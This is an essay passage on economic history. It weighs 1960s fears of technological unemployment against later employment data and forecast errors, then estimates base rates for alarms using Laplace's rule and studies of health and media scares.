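The boom is useful as evidence because economists had disagreed publicly about it beforehand. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers blamed unemployment on "fiscal drag", meaning that as a recovery raised incomes, tax revenue grew faster than government spending, and the recovery stalled before everyone had work. In October 1963 the Council's chairman told a Senate committee that a huge tax cut would by itself bring unemployment down to 4 percent. The Council also said the groups with the highest unemployment would benefit most.

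Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, argued the other side in the same hearings. He said technology and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labour away from people with little schooling and towards people with a lot. He concluded that a general rise in spending would lead to shortages of skilled workers and push up prices before unemployment fell to 4 percent. In *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, Killingsworth (1979) recalled that the tax cut eventually came to $13 billion, about a hundred times what the government was then spending under its main training act.

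Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 percent. Unemployment fell to about 5 percent by the end of that year and 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, faster than the Council had forecast. Machines kept improving over the same period. The Commission called these two years the best evidence that growth in spending could offset growth in productivity and the labour force.

The fall in unemployment would have been very surprising if machines had been destroying jobs faster than spending could create them, but roughly what one would expect if the problem was weak demand. It therefore supports the Commission's explanation more than the alternative, provided that nothing else lowered unemployment at the same time.

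### The war as a rival explanation

The United States was also sending large numbers of men to Vietnam. The Commission wrote that expansionary policy and the demands of the war had together reduced unemployment, but it did not try to separate their effects.

War lowers unemployment partly through orders for aircraft and ammunition, which put people to work. Those orders are a form of aggregate demand. If they caused the fall in unemployment, the tax cut deserves less credit, but the claim that spending determines the number of jobs is as strong as before. The military draft, however, reduces the unemployment rate without creating jobs. It takes young men out of the civilian labour force, and in the 1960s it drove others into college, where students could put off service.

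Killingsworth estimated how much of the fall came from causes other than the tax cut. From early 1964 to the lowest month of 1969, unemployment fell by 2.1 percentage points, from 5.4 to 3.3 percent. He attributed 1.6 of these points to the following:

- 0.9 points to the draft and the young men it sent to college
- 0.5 points to a decision in 1965 to count people on certain government work programmes as employed, and to the growth of those programmes
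- 0.2 points to further changes of definition in 1967

Without these, he concluded, the rate would not have fallen below about 4.9 percent.

His sum runs to 1969, but the Commission was writing at the end of 1965, when 1.3 points of the 2.1-point fall had already happened. The 1967 definitions came too late to affect that part of the fall, and the draft can have had only part of its eventual effect, since the military build-up continued into 1968. The fall of 0.4 points during 1964 came before the build-up and is fairly good evidence that the tax cut had an effect. The fall of 0.9 points during 1965 is much harder to interpret, because the tax cut, war orders and the draft overlapped.

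Counting jobs instead of the unemployed avoids part of the difficulty, because drafting a man cannot add to the number of civilians at work. That number rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, compared with an average of 1.1 million a year since 1960. Some of the increase came from relabelling people on work programmes, but even Killingsworth's full estimate of 0.5 points for 1969 would be only about 400,000 people. The economy could still create jobs in large numbers when spending rose, which is strong evidence against the memorandum's forecast of a permanent jobless class.

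The gains of the least schooled in 1965 do little to show whether the queue or the Vietnam War was responsible, since both would have helped people at the back. King (1976), in *The Unemployment Impact of the Vietnam War*, estimated that the war caused at least half of the fall in unemployment between the fiscal years 1965 and 1969, and that people who had not finished high school benefited disproportionately. Better-schooled young men left for the army or for college, and others filled their jobs. War factories also hire many production workers. Production workers in durable goods, such as vehicles and machinery, rose from 10.4 percent of civilian employment in 1964 to 10.9 percent in 1965, a bigger change than in the whole peacetime expansion from 1961 to 1964, though an ordinary boom in car sales might have caused the same rise.

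King's work is not independent support for Killingsworth, who supervised the dissertation and whose own estimate for the draft comes from a paper they wrote together. Killingsworth was also defending a position that most of his profession had mocked. The Council of Economic Advisers had a reputation to protect too, and King noted that it denied defence spending had driven the economy towards full employment. Economists of that school tended to credit the government's policies with the jobs and blame the war for the inflation.

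Killingsworth therefore has a reasonable case that the Commission was too quick to dismiss lasting damage to workers with little schooling. He did not argue that work was running out, and his figures don't support that claim.

### The verdict, and the people it left out

The Commission rejected the "extreme view" that the United States was about to produce so much with so little labour that paid employment would become obsolete. The members thought the evidence did not support this view and that it drew attention away from real problems. They also rejected the complacent belief that technical change caused no serious problems. Their own position was that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They argued that new machines help determine which people lose their jobs, and where, while total spending determines how many are out of work at any time and for how long. If unemployment crept up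 again, they would hold public policy responsible.

Half a century later, the blog Conversable Economist called the automation fear of the early 1960s unfounded. That is fair as a judgement on national unemployment, but too broad given the Commission's account of particular workers.

Farming was the largest case. Between 1947 and 1964, output per hour on farms grew by 5.7 percent a year while farm output grew by only 1.4 percent, so farms needed about 4 percent fewer hours of labour each year. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Those with a good education generally built new lives elsewhere. Too many others "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". They had poor rural schooling and no skills that city employers wanted, and they often faced racial discrimination.

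Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in the seven years after 1947, as better machinery arrived and customers turned to oil and gas. Miners had specialised skills and lived in isolated places that often had no other employers. In his introduction, Bowen called Appalachia, the mountain region where many of them lived, evidence of the country's failure to cope. Towns that depended on repairing steam engines lost their economic base when diesel locomotives replaced steam.

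National averages hid most of this. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Machines did not cause all of these losses, since firms also move, fail and lose customers, and the Commission said it had no good measure of the distress. The evidence justified a miner's fear in 1950 for the future of mining jobs, but it gave very little reason to expect the whole country to run out of work.

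The report went on to propose remedies, including public jobs and a minimum family income, and gave official projections of employment for 1975.

### Disagreement inside and outside the Commission

All fourteen members signed the report, but seven added general comments with opposing criticisms. The three union leaders, Reuther, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes, joined by Young and the consultant Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, regretted that the report lacked urgency. They pointed out that productivity growth had risen by more than 50 percent since before the war. Philip Sporn of the American Electric Power Company, joined by Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, complained that the report contained too little about the good that technology had done. Sporn wrote that automation was a logical extension of 200 years of progress, not a radical departure from the past.

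The union leaders' figure is correct for private business as a whole, where growth rose from 2 to 3.2 percent a year. Outside farming, where nearly all their members worked, the growth rate had risen by only a quarter. Still, the two groups differed more in tone than on the facts. The union side agreed that the problems of the coming decade could be solved economically and saw the obstacles as political. Sporn wanted vigorous programmes "without delay" for people displaced by new technology. None of the seven claimed that machines were about to end work. That agreement is notable because the panel included both unions and manufacturers, though Leontief suspected that the members had reached it by leaving out the hardest questions.

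Above all, he thought the commission should have asked whether extra spending must always create work for people. He asked readers to imagine a commission on the future of horses, meeting in 1907. The number of American horses had been rising for as long as anyone could remember, and reached 20 million in 1910. Their working hours were getting shorter. The commission would have projected the trend and recommended enough spending to keep every horse employed. Then cars, lorries and tractors arrived. Farm output kept growing and output per horse rose sharply, but the extra spending went on machines and petrol, so no budget deficit could have kept the horses employed.

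Leontief did not expect people to share that fate, because they can vote and would not allow it. He thought the real issue was how income would be divided between wage earners and the owners of the machines. But his example of the horses shows that the Commission's remedy assumes output can grow as fast as the accounting rule requires. The rule holds for horses as well as for people, and once a machine can do nearly everything a worker does, no achievable growth is enough.

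In 1907 there were cars on the roads but no tractors on farms, so a survey of the machines then in use would have missed the tractor, which mattered most to farm horses. The Commission relied on Lynn's and Mansfield's timetables to guard against a similar surprise, but they covered only about ten years. Congress had asked about the next decade, and Bowen wrote that the Commission had not attempted to deal with the distant future. The members said it was beyond their knowledge whether the computer would prove more revolutionary than the telephone or electric power.

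## Scoring the predictions of the 1960s

Most forecasts from the 1960s have passed their deadlines, so an observer can now mark them. A bare "right" or "wrong" wastes information. A forecaster may see a change coming and misjudge its speed, or describe correctly what would follow from a condition that never arose. Four marks are more useful:

- Direction: did the number rise or fall as predicted?
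- Size: how much of the change did the forecaster foresee?
- Date: in what year, if ever, did the predicted figure arrive?
- Conditions: did the forecaster's assumptions hold, and if not, what would the forecast have been with the real values?

The size of a predicted change is easy to score badly, because comparing only final numbers favors forecasts about occupations that hardly change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts American jobs, expected the number of psychologists to grow from 33,200 to 56,000 during the 1970s, but by the end there were 106,000. The Bureau expected the number of cabinetmakers to grow from 70,000 to 72,700, but there were 85,000. Carey and Kasunic, in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, calculated that the first forecast missed the final number by 47 percent and the second by only 14.5 percent. Yet the Bureau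 had foreseen 31 percent of the growth in psychologists and just 18 percent of the growth in cabinetmakers.

### The projections for 1975

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project employment in 1975, that is, to estimate it under certain assumptions. The Commission assumed that the government would not let demand grow slowly again, and the Bureau assumed an unemployment rate of 3 percent. The actual rate in 1975 was 8.5 percent, the highest since 1941, according to the Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*.

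The table compares the main projections with what happened. The actual industry figures come from the *Economic Report of the President* (2002), which reprints the Bureau's payroll counts, and the figure for professional workers comes from the Bureau's monthly *Employment and Earnings* (1976).

| | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 | Projected change from 1964 | Actual change | Projected level first reached |
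|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 88.7m | 85.8m | +26% | +24% | 1976 |
| Manufacturing jobs | 19.7m | 18.3m | +14% | +6% | 1968 |
| State and local government jobs | 12.2m | 11.9m | +69% | +65% | 1977 |
| Private service jobs (health, hotels, repairs and so on) | 12.3m | 13.9m | +43% | +60% | 1972 |
| Professional and technical workers | 13.2m | 12.7m | +54% | +48% | After 1975 |

The Bureau correctly predicted the direction of every change, which was not very hard in a growing country. It also came close on the size of the change in several rows, even though the main condition it assumed was far from met.

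The projection of total employment looks 2.9 million too high, but part of that gap arises because it counted workers from the age of 14, while the Bureau later counted them from 16. Applying the projected growth of 26 percent to the newer count for 1964 gives about 87.3 million, which is about 1.5 million too high.

The 1.5 million shortfall is the net result of two larger errors that partly cancelled. With 3 percent unemployment, the projected 87.3 million people in work implies a labour force of 90 million, but the actual labour force was 93.8 million. At 3 percent unemployment, that larger labour force would have put employment 3.6 million above the projection. Unemployment was actually 8.5 percent, which reduced employment by 5.1 million and left it 1.5 million below the projection.

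The recession explains only about 3.3 million of the missing 5.1 million jobs. Unemployment was still 4.9 percent in 1973, at the top of the previous boom, and it had not averaged 3 percent or less over a whole year since 1953. The gap between 3 and 4.9 percent accounts for the other 1.8 million or so, and the Bureau's projection would have been too high by that much even in a good year.

The manufacturing figure was wrong almost entirely because of the slump. Manufacturing employment exceeded the projection in 1968, 1973 and 1979, when it reached 21 million. If machines had permanently eliminated the 1.4 million jobs missing in 1975, factories would not have needed so many people four years later. Comparing years of similar prosperity is a simple way to avoid mistaking the effects of the business cycle for those of technology.

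The Bureau had said in 1966 that "1975" stood for some year in the middle of the decade when its assumptions described the economy. Rosenthal (1999) repeats this defence in *The quality of BLS projections*. It is reasonable, but no year in the mid-1970s had the assumed 3 percent unemployment, so a strict reader could never have scored the forecast. Using the actual unemployment rate in the calculation, as above, avoids this problem.

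The Bureau also projected 75.9 million nonfarm payroll jobs for 1975. There were 76.9 million, even though unemployment was the worst in over three decades. It expected professional and technical workers to make up 14.9 percent of everyone employed, and they made up 15 percent, though the Bureau had redrawn its occupational categories in 1971, so the match may be partly luck. The Bureau also concluded that demand for less skilled workers would not fall. Rosenthal's figures for 1960 to 1975 show that jobs for machine operators and labourers grew by 11 percent, less than the projected 18 percent. Farm work shrank by 43 percent, compared with a projected 38 percent.

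The Commission projected nonwhite unemployment in 1975 under two conditions. If nonwhite workers kept their 1964 share of each occupation, the Commission warned, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national rate. If they continued moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would be about two and a half times the national rate. In December 1975 the rate was 13.7 percent for black and other nonwhite workers and 8.3 percent nationally, a ratio of less than two. Relative to the national rate, these workers did better than either forecast, but 13.7 percent was still far above the 7.5 percent that the more hopeful forecast implied with 3 percent national unemployment.

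### What the Bureau got wrong about people and machines

The extra workers who appeared in 1975 were mostly women. In 1965 the Bureau projected that 40.3 percent of women aged 25 to 34 would be in the labour force in 1980, but the actual share was 65.3 percent. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, explained that the analysts had thought of paid work and raising children as incompatible, and had not expected births to fall so far. They projected 35.9 million women in total in the 1980 labour force, and there were 44.7 million. Fullerton doubted that anyone in 1965 would have believed a forecast of the true figure.

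This mistake was much larger than any the Bureau made about automation, and it makes the alarm of the 1960s look more mistaken. In the years when machines were supposed to be making workers unnecessary, the economy needed jobs for almost nine million more women than the official forecasters expected. Employment still grew from 69.3 million in 1964 to 99.3 million in 1980.

The Bureau also overestimated productivity growth. Tschetter's *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* examines three projections of the 1980 economy, published in 1970, 1973 and 1976. The 1970 projection overestimated the economy's potential output by 17 percent. Almost all of the error came from output per hour outside farming, even though the forecasters had assumed only modest departures from past trends. Productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, which Tschetter blamed partly on higher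 energy prices and the number of inexperienced workers. As between 1953 and 1960, unemployment rose while productivity grew slowly, which is evidence against machines as the cause of the unemployment.

The effects of machines are easier to see in the forecast errors for single occupations. The Bureau multiplied the expected size of each industry by the expected share of its staff in each occupation, so Carey and Kasunic could see which estimate was wrong. The Bureau expected the number of telephone operators to grow slowly during the 1970s. The number fell, and the forecast for 1980 was 181,000 too high, because operators' share of the telephone industry's staff shrank faster than expected. The forecast for bank tellers was far too low because banking grew much faster than expected. The Bureau also underestimated the number of cashiers by 444,000, at a time when people were talking about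 a "cashless society".

An error in a projected staffing share only hints that technology was responsible, since the same kind of error explains the unexpected boom in psychologists and lawyers. The evidence is stronger for typists. Fullerton, Andreassen and colleagues (1997) found in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* that the Bureau had correctly expected industries to use fewer typists by 1995 but underestimated the fall.

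The Bureau forecast total employment well but was too optimistic about shrinking occupations, so its overall record was a poor guide for workers such as telephone operators. Of the 64 occupations that Carey and Kasunic could compare, 18 lost jobs during the 1970s. The Bureau failed to foresee 12 of those declines and underestimated the others. Its forecasts for shrinking occupations were off by an average of 38 percent, against 16 percent for growing ones. The pattern continued from 1984 to 1995. Rosenthal reports that of 348 occupations checked for that period, the Bureau got the direction wrong for 96, 80 of which declined. It had projected declines for only 39 of about 500 occupations, and Rosenthal suspected that it was reluctant to forecast bad news.

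A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple alternative. Carey and Kasunic extended each occupation's past trend in a straight line, which came closer than the Bureau's projection in 46 of the 64 cases. But the trend lines missed by a wide margin in some large occupations, so the Bureau did slightly better when they weighted occupations by size, with an average error of 14.1 percent against 15.1 percent for the trend lines.

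Rosenthal compared five sets of projections made between 1960 and the mid-1980s. The error in total employment ranged from almost nothing to 5.6 percent, and the average error for detailed occupations stayed between 21 and 24 percent. Neither improved over time, despite better data and bigger models. Rosenthal, who ran the office that made the projections, judged them generously, noting that two of the sets would have been within 1 percent if checked against figures from two years before the target. That is a fair point about usefulness, but forecasters who can choose the comparison year after seeing the results will nearly always appear accurate.

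### The alarmed and the hopeful

The Bureau's economists extended existing trends. Others in the same period predicted a break with the past, and those predictions should be scored on the same four points.

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared the automatic machine to slave labour, with which no free worker could compete on price. He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He estimated that the new machines would take roughly ten to twenty years to become established, unless a war sped things up.

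Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made the boldest claim about capability. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The book reprints material from 1960, so later writers date the prediction differently, and the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Simon was not alarmed, though writers who quote the sentence as an automation alarm usually leave this out. He expected people to keep the jobs in which their disadvantage against machines was smallest, and thought that worry about automation distracted from real problems of scarcity.

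In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener sketched a hopeful future for leisure in America, in which people worked 1,100 hours a year, with four-day weeks, seven-and-a-half-hour days and thirteen weeks of holiday. They called their projections "surprise-free", meaning that the projections extended existing trends and left out upheavals.

The 1964 memorandum "The Triple Revolution" predicted that productivity would grow ever faster and that private industry would add no significant number of jobs.

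| | Direction | Size | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener, 1950: unemployment worse than the 1930s | Wrong | At most 6.8% in any year up to 1970, against 20.1% in 1935 | Due 1960–70; never came | A war would bring it sooner; the Korean War began in 1950 |
| Memorandum, 1964: no significant growth in private jobs | Wrong | 14 million more private payroll jobs by 1973 | None given | Machines had to spread through services, and raised productivity there less than forecasters expected |
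| Simon, 1965: machines capable of any human work | Right | Well short of "any work" in 1985 | Missed by decades | None |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: a 1,100-hour working year | Right | Roughly 1,800 hours in 2000 | Due 2000; not reached | No great surprises, which the oil shocks of the 1970s arguably broke |

Later data count against both of the memorandum's defences, hidden discouraged workers and military spending. If more and more people had been giving up the search for work, the share of adults in the labour force should have fallen, but it rose from 58.7 percent in 1964 to 60.8 percent in 1973. Military spending shrank as a share of the economy after 1968, yet private payrolls grew by another 7 million jobs by 1973. The forecast of faster productivity growth was also wrong, as productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

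These people were wrong for different reasons. Simon was wrong about capability. By 1985 computers could play respectable chess and diagnose some diseases from a list of symptoms, but they could not hold a conversation, tidy a room or read a badly written letter. Systems able to do a broad range of mental work arrived in the 2020s, about forty years late. For someone choosing a career in 1965, a forecast that is off by a whole working life is wrong. Its failure is weaker evidence about whether machines can ever match human work, and it does not prove, as some people claim, that they never will.

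Norbert Wiener overestimated how quickly businesses would adopt automation. The machines he described were possible, and engineers built many of them. The first industrial robot started work in a General Motors factory in 1961, early in the period his prediction covered, but robots remained rare for years afterwards. Offices changed slowly too. According to Employment and Earnings, the United States still had 1.7 million bookkeepers and 3.2 million secretaries in 1975. By then, computers had also created jobs, including about 360,000 for programmers and other specialists, 295,000 for computer operators and 250,000 for key punch operators, who typed data in a form that computers could read.

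The memorandum's signers misjudged demand. They saw factories producing more with fewer hours of work and concluded that people would run out of things to buy. Instead, spending moved towards health care, schools, shops and restaurants. State and local government, which employs most teachers, added 4.7 million jobs between 1964 and 1975, and private services added 5.2 million.

Kahn and Anthony Wiener were hopeful, but they were also wrong about demand. Output per hour nearly doubled between 1965 and 2000, so an American who worked 1,100 hours in 2000 could have produced about as much as someone working full time in 1965. Most people instead kept working and bought more. Both Kahn and Wiener and the memorandum's signers had assumed that people would soon have enough, and their predictions failed because people kept spending more.

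### What the reassured missed after 1973

The forecasts of mass unemployment were wrong, but the decades after 1973 were hard on many of the workers the alarm had been about. The Commission's forecast ended in 1975, so its members are not to blame for missing what came later. But people who cite their report as general reassurance about automation should account for those later hardships.

Factory work is the clearest case. Manufacturing provided 26 percent of payroll jobs in 1973 and 13 percent in 2001. At first only the share fell, because total employment was growing, but then the number of factory jobs fell too, from 21 million in 1979 to 17.7 million in 2001 and about 11.5 million in 2010. The Bureau did not foresee the decline. In the early 1980s it projected that jobs for craft workers, machine operators and labourers would grow by 18 percent over the decade, but they grew by 1 percent.

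Imports are another possible explanation for the loss of factory jobs. Tschetter found that the Bureau had overestimated 1980 factory employment in all three of its projections, and listed the recession, the oil price and a surge in steel and car imports among the reasons. The 1970 projection had imports growing more slowly than the economy, but they grew much faster. The Bureau expected jobs in clothing factories to grow by 1.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1980, but they fell by 1 percent a year. *The China Syndrome*, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013), attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Automation could account for much of the rest, but the rest also includes every other cause, so subtracting the effect of imports doesn't isolate the effect of machines.

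Men were leaving the labour force as well. In 1965 the Bureau projected that 83.7 percent of men aged 55 to 64 would be working or looking for work in 1980, but only 71.4 percent were. For men aged 45 to 54, it projected 95 percent, and the actual figure was 90.3 percent. The unemployment rate, which had reassured people in the 1960s, missed this decline because it excludes people who are not looking for work. Some of these men had lost jobs in declining industries. Others retired early because pensions had become more generous, or qualified for disability benefits that had become easier to get. Only the first group fits the 1960s alarm about automation, and economists still disagree about the proportions.

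Economists give technology its largest role in explaining changes in pay. Inequality rose quickly in the early 1980s, and from the late 1980s pay in the middle of the scale grew more slowly than pay at the top and the bottom. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, compared groups of workers by how much of their work consisted of routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly. They concluded that the relative wage losses of the most exposed groups accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. After adjusting for inflation, men who had not finished high school earned about 15 percent less in 2016 than in 1980.

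David Card and John DiNardo's *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002) had pointed out a timing problem with explanations of this kind. Inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when few offices had personal computers and inflation was eroding the minimum wage, and levelled off in the 1990s, when computers were spreading widely. Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure partly answers this objection because it covers factory machinery and other automation as well as computers. It does not settle how much unions, trade and minimum wages mattered, because those often changed in the same industries at the same time. Automation was probably a major cause of the change in relative pay, but its exact share depends on the method used to estimate it.

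The forecast of a country without work was still wrong. American nonfarm payrolls grew from 77 million jobs in 1973 to 132 million in 2001, while factories lost about 2.5 million. But a steelworker who feared in 1966 that machines would make it impossible to earn a good living without a diploma would have been wrong for about a decade and increasingly right after that.

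## Counting earlier alarms and turning the count into a probability

The 1960s alarm failed as a forecast of mass unemployment, but one case is not enough to estimate a base rate. That requires listing similar alarms and recording how each turned out. The rate depends heavily on which alarms one includes and how bad things had to get for an alarm to count as true.

### Writing the rules before the list

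Anyone who collects examples first and defines the class afterwards will probably end up with a class that suits the examples. It is safer to write two rules before looking at how anything turned out. An inclusion rule decides which alarms belong on the list, and an outcome rule decides what would make one of them true. For forecasts of mass technological unemployment, the rules might be:

- Inclusion: someone with a national audience forecast that machines would leave a large part of a country's workforce without work, and enough time has passed to judge the forecast.
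- Outcome: at least a tenth of the workforce was out of work for five years or more, and the joblessness continued after total spending had recovered.

The condition about spending is needed for cases like that of James Davis, the US Secretary of Labor. In 1927 Davis asked whether automatic machinery would leave the country with "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment". Six years later about a quarter of American workers had no job. Someone who checked only the unemployment rate would mark Davis's worry as vindicated, but this unemployment came from the Depression and ended once spending recovered.

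Davis's question appears in *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, an article from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants faster innovation. The article presents a series of old warnings as if they were this year's news, then gives their dates. A collection like that is useful mainly for finding failed alarms, since its compilers had no reason to include warnings that came true.

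Here are eight of the best-known job alarms, with the two rules applied:

| Alarm | Forecast | Fits the inclusion rule? | Lasting mass unemployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites and handloom weavers, 1810s | Machines would ruin particular trades | No, too narrow | No, though the weavers' trade collapsed |
| James Davis, 1927 | Chronic unemployment, posed as a question | No | No; the Depression had another cause |
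| Ewan Clague, 1935 | Machines would displace workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them | Yes | No |
| Norbert Wiener, 1950 | Unemployment worse than in the 1930s | Yes | No |
| Triple Revolution memorandum, 1964 | A permanent jobless class | Yes | No |
| Wassily Leontief, 1983 | "Massive problems of unemployment" over 30 to 40 years | Yes | No |
| Jeremy Rifkin, 1995 | A world with little paid work; no firm date | Yes, loosely | Not so far |
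| Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013 | 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation | No, a claim about capability | Too early to say |

The economist Leontief gave the clearest deadline. In 1983 he forecast mass unemployment and "dislocation" within forty years. Many factory towns did suffer dislocation, but mass unemployment was the larger claim, and American unemployment averaged less than 4 percent in 2023.

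People misread Frey and Osborne's 47 percent more often than any other figure. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged 70 occupations by hand, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The 47 percent is the share of American jobs in occupations to which the model gave a probability above 70 percent of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Newspapers often repeated the number as if half the country's workers would soon lose their jobs. A test of the estimate in 2033, when the two decades end, should check what machines can do as well as who has a job.

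Five alarms qualify under the strict rule, and none came true. A looser rule would keep all eight and count Frey and Osborne as another failure, giving none in eight. Adding every warning from a minister or newspaper columnist could probably bring the number of alarms to twenty.

### From none in eight to 10 percent

Dividing zero by eight gives a base rate of zero, which is useless as a starting point. Evidence updates odds by multiplying them, so someone who started at zero would stay there even if every office in the country closed.

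The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better rule in the eighteenth century. If the feared harm came in *s* of *n* past cases, then:

chance of harm in the next case = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

When no past alarm was true, this becomes 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). It gives 10 percent after eight false alarms and about 4.5 percent after twenty.

The formula can be explained by picturing a line one metre long. A marker falls on it at random, and the distance from the left end to the marker stands for the unknown share of such alarms that are true. One ball then falls at random for each past alarm. A ball to the left of the marker is a true alarm, and a ball to the right is a false one. If eight balls have all landed to the right, they and the marker divide the line into ten gaps. Because everything fell at random and the widths of the gaps are unknown, the ninth ball, which stands for the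 next alarm, is equally likely to land in any of them. Only one gap lies to the left of the marker, so the chance that the next alarm is true is 1 in 10.

Evidence about the present case changes these odds. Suppose an observer finds evidence that is five times as probable if the AI alarm is true as if it is false (the number is invented). This multiplies the odds by five. After eight false alarms, the odds were 1 to 9 and become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36 percent. After twenty, they were 1 to 21 and become 5 to 21, or about 19 percent. After *n* false alarms, the evidence must be *n* + 1 times as probable under a true alarm as under a false one to make the alarm as likely as not. That is nine times after eight false alarms and twenty-one times after twenty.

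Eight false alarms are too few to rule out a fairly high rate of true ones. If a quarter of all such alarms were true, eight in a row would still be false about one time in ten.

Laplace's rule also assumes a starting probability. With no cases, it gives 50 percent, as if the observer had already seen one true alarm and one false one. Many people would consider that far too high for something as drastic as the end of mass employment. Someone who started at 1 in 10, and gave that belief as much weight as ten real cases, would arrive at 1 in 18, or about 6 percent, after the eight false alarms. With only eight cases, the starting belief still has a large effect on the answer.

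### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Warnings about health and the environment have a very different record. The most careful count is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Union's environment agency. The agency's earlier volume on the subject had covered only warnings that governments ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved needless, but received no suitable ones.

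Hansen and Tickner went looking for them. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction, most of them from a handful of books critical of regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not there. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67 percent. Their table sorts the cases like this:

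- 28 were real risks.
- 32 remained undecided.
- 11 were alarms on which no regulator had acted.
- 7 looked false only because critics had considered one risk and ignored others.
- 6 involved a trade-off, where removing one risk might create another.
- 4 were false alarms.

The four were the American swine flu programme of 1976, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a leaf blight returned. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

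In the swine flu case, officials reasoned partly by counting past cases. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus of 1918, and one of them died. A new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics had also come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested one every eleven years. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. No epidemic followed, and officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with a rare nerve disease, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

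Applied to three epidemics in three cases, Laplace's rule gives an 80 percent chance of a fourth. Three cases is a small sample, and it was probably biased, because a new strain that infected a few hundred people and died out in earlier decades could easily have gone unnoticed. A bad reference class can therefore cause a false alarm as easily as false comfort. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. They take a similar view of saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism later found to be irrelevant to humans, so both false alarms were arguably warranted.

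Hansen and Tickner settled 32 of the 88 cases on their list one way or the other, and 28 of those 32, or 88 percent, were real risks. This is not the base rate for health warnings in general. The list began with cases that critics of regulation had offered as examples of needless fear, so we would expect few true alarms in it. The fact that nearly a third of all 88 cases were real risks seriously undermines those critics' case, but it doesn't show how often a new warning about a chemical is right.

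The definition also lowers the number of false alarms. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened parents across Britain, and large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a false alarm because no regulator withdrew the vaccine. That makes sense for a study of overregulation, but most people would call the scare a false alarm. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false lowers the share of real risks among the settled cases to 65 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.

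Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued instead that the count included too many real risks. Cox supported testing precaution against its record, but thought the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. In some cases they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. If Cox were right about half of the 28 risks labelled real, there would be 14 real risks and 15 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real would fall to just under half. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could check.

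Much also depends on what "real" means, as the case of acid rain shows. Critics had written that it posed little or no threat to America's forests, crops or lakes. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east were. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because some harm had occurred. By that standard the handloom weavers' alarm was real too. The job alarms score zero partly because the outcome rule counts them only if a national catastrophe followed, whereas the health warnings counted if there was a hazard and people, animals or trees were exposed to it.

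### Novels, radio and comic books

A third possible class is fears about what new media do to people, especially the young. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the paediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. People had similar fears about novels in the eighteenth century and, after radio, about comic books, television, video games and social media.

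The psychologist Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new device spreads quickly, and people connect it with something that already worries them, such as youth crime. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start over by asking whether the device as a whole harms children as a whole. Before they reach the more useful questions, about which children and which uses, another device arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

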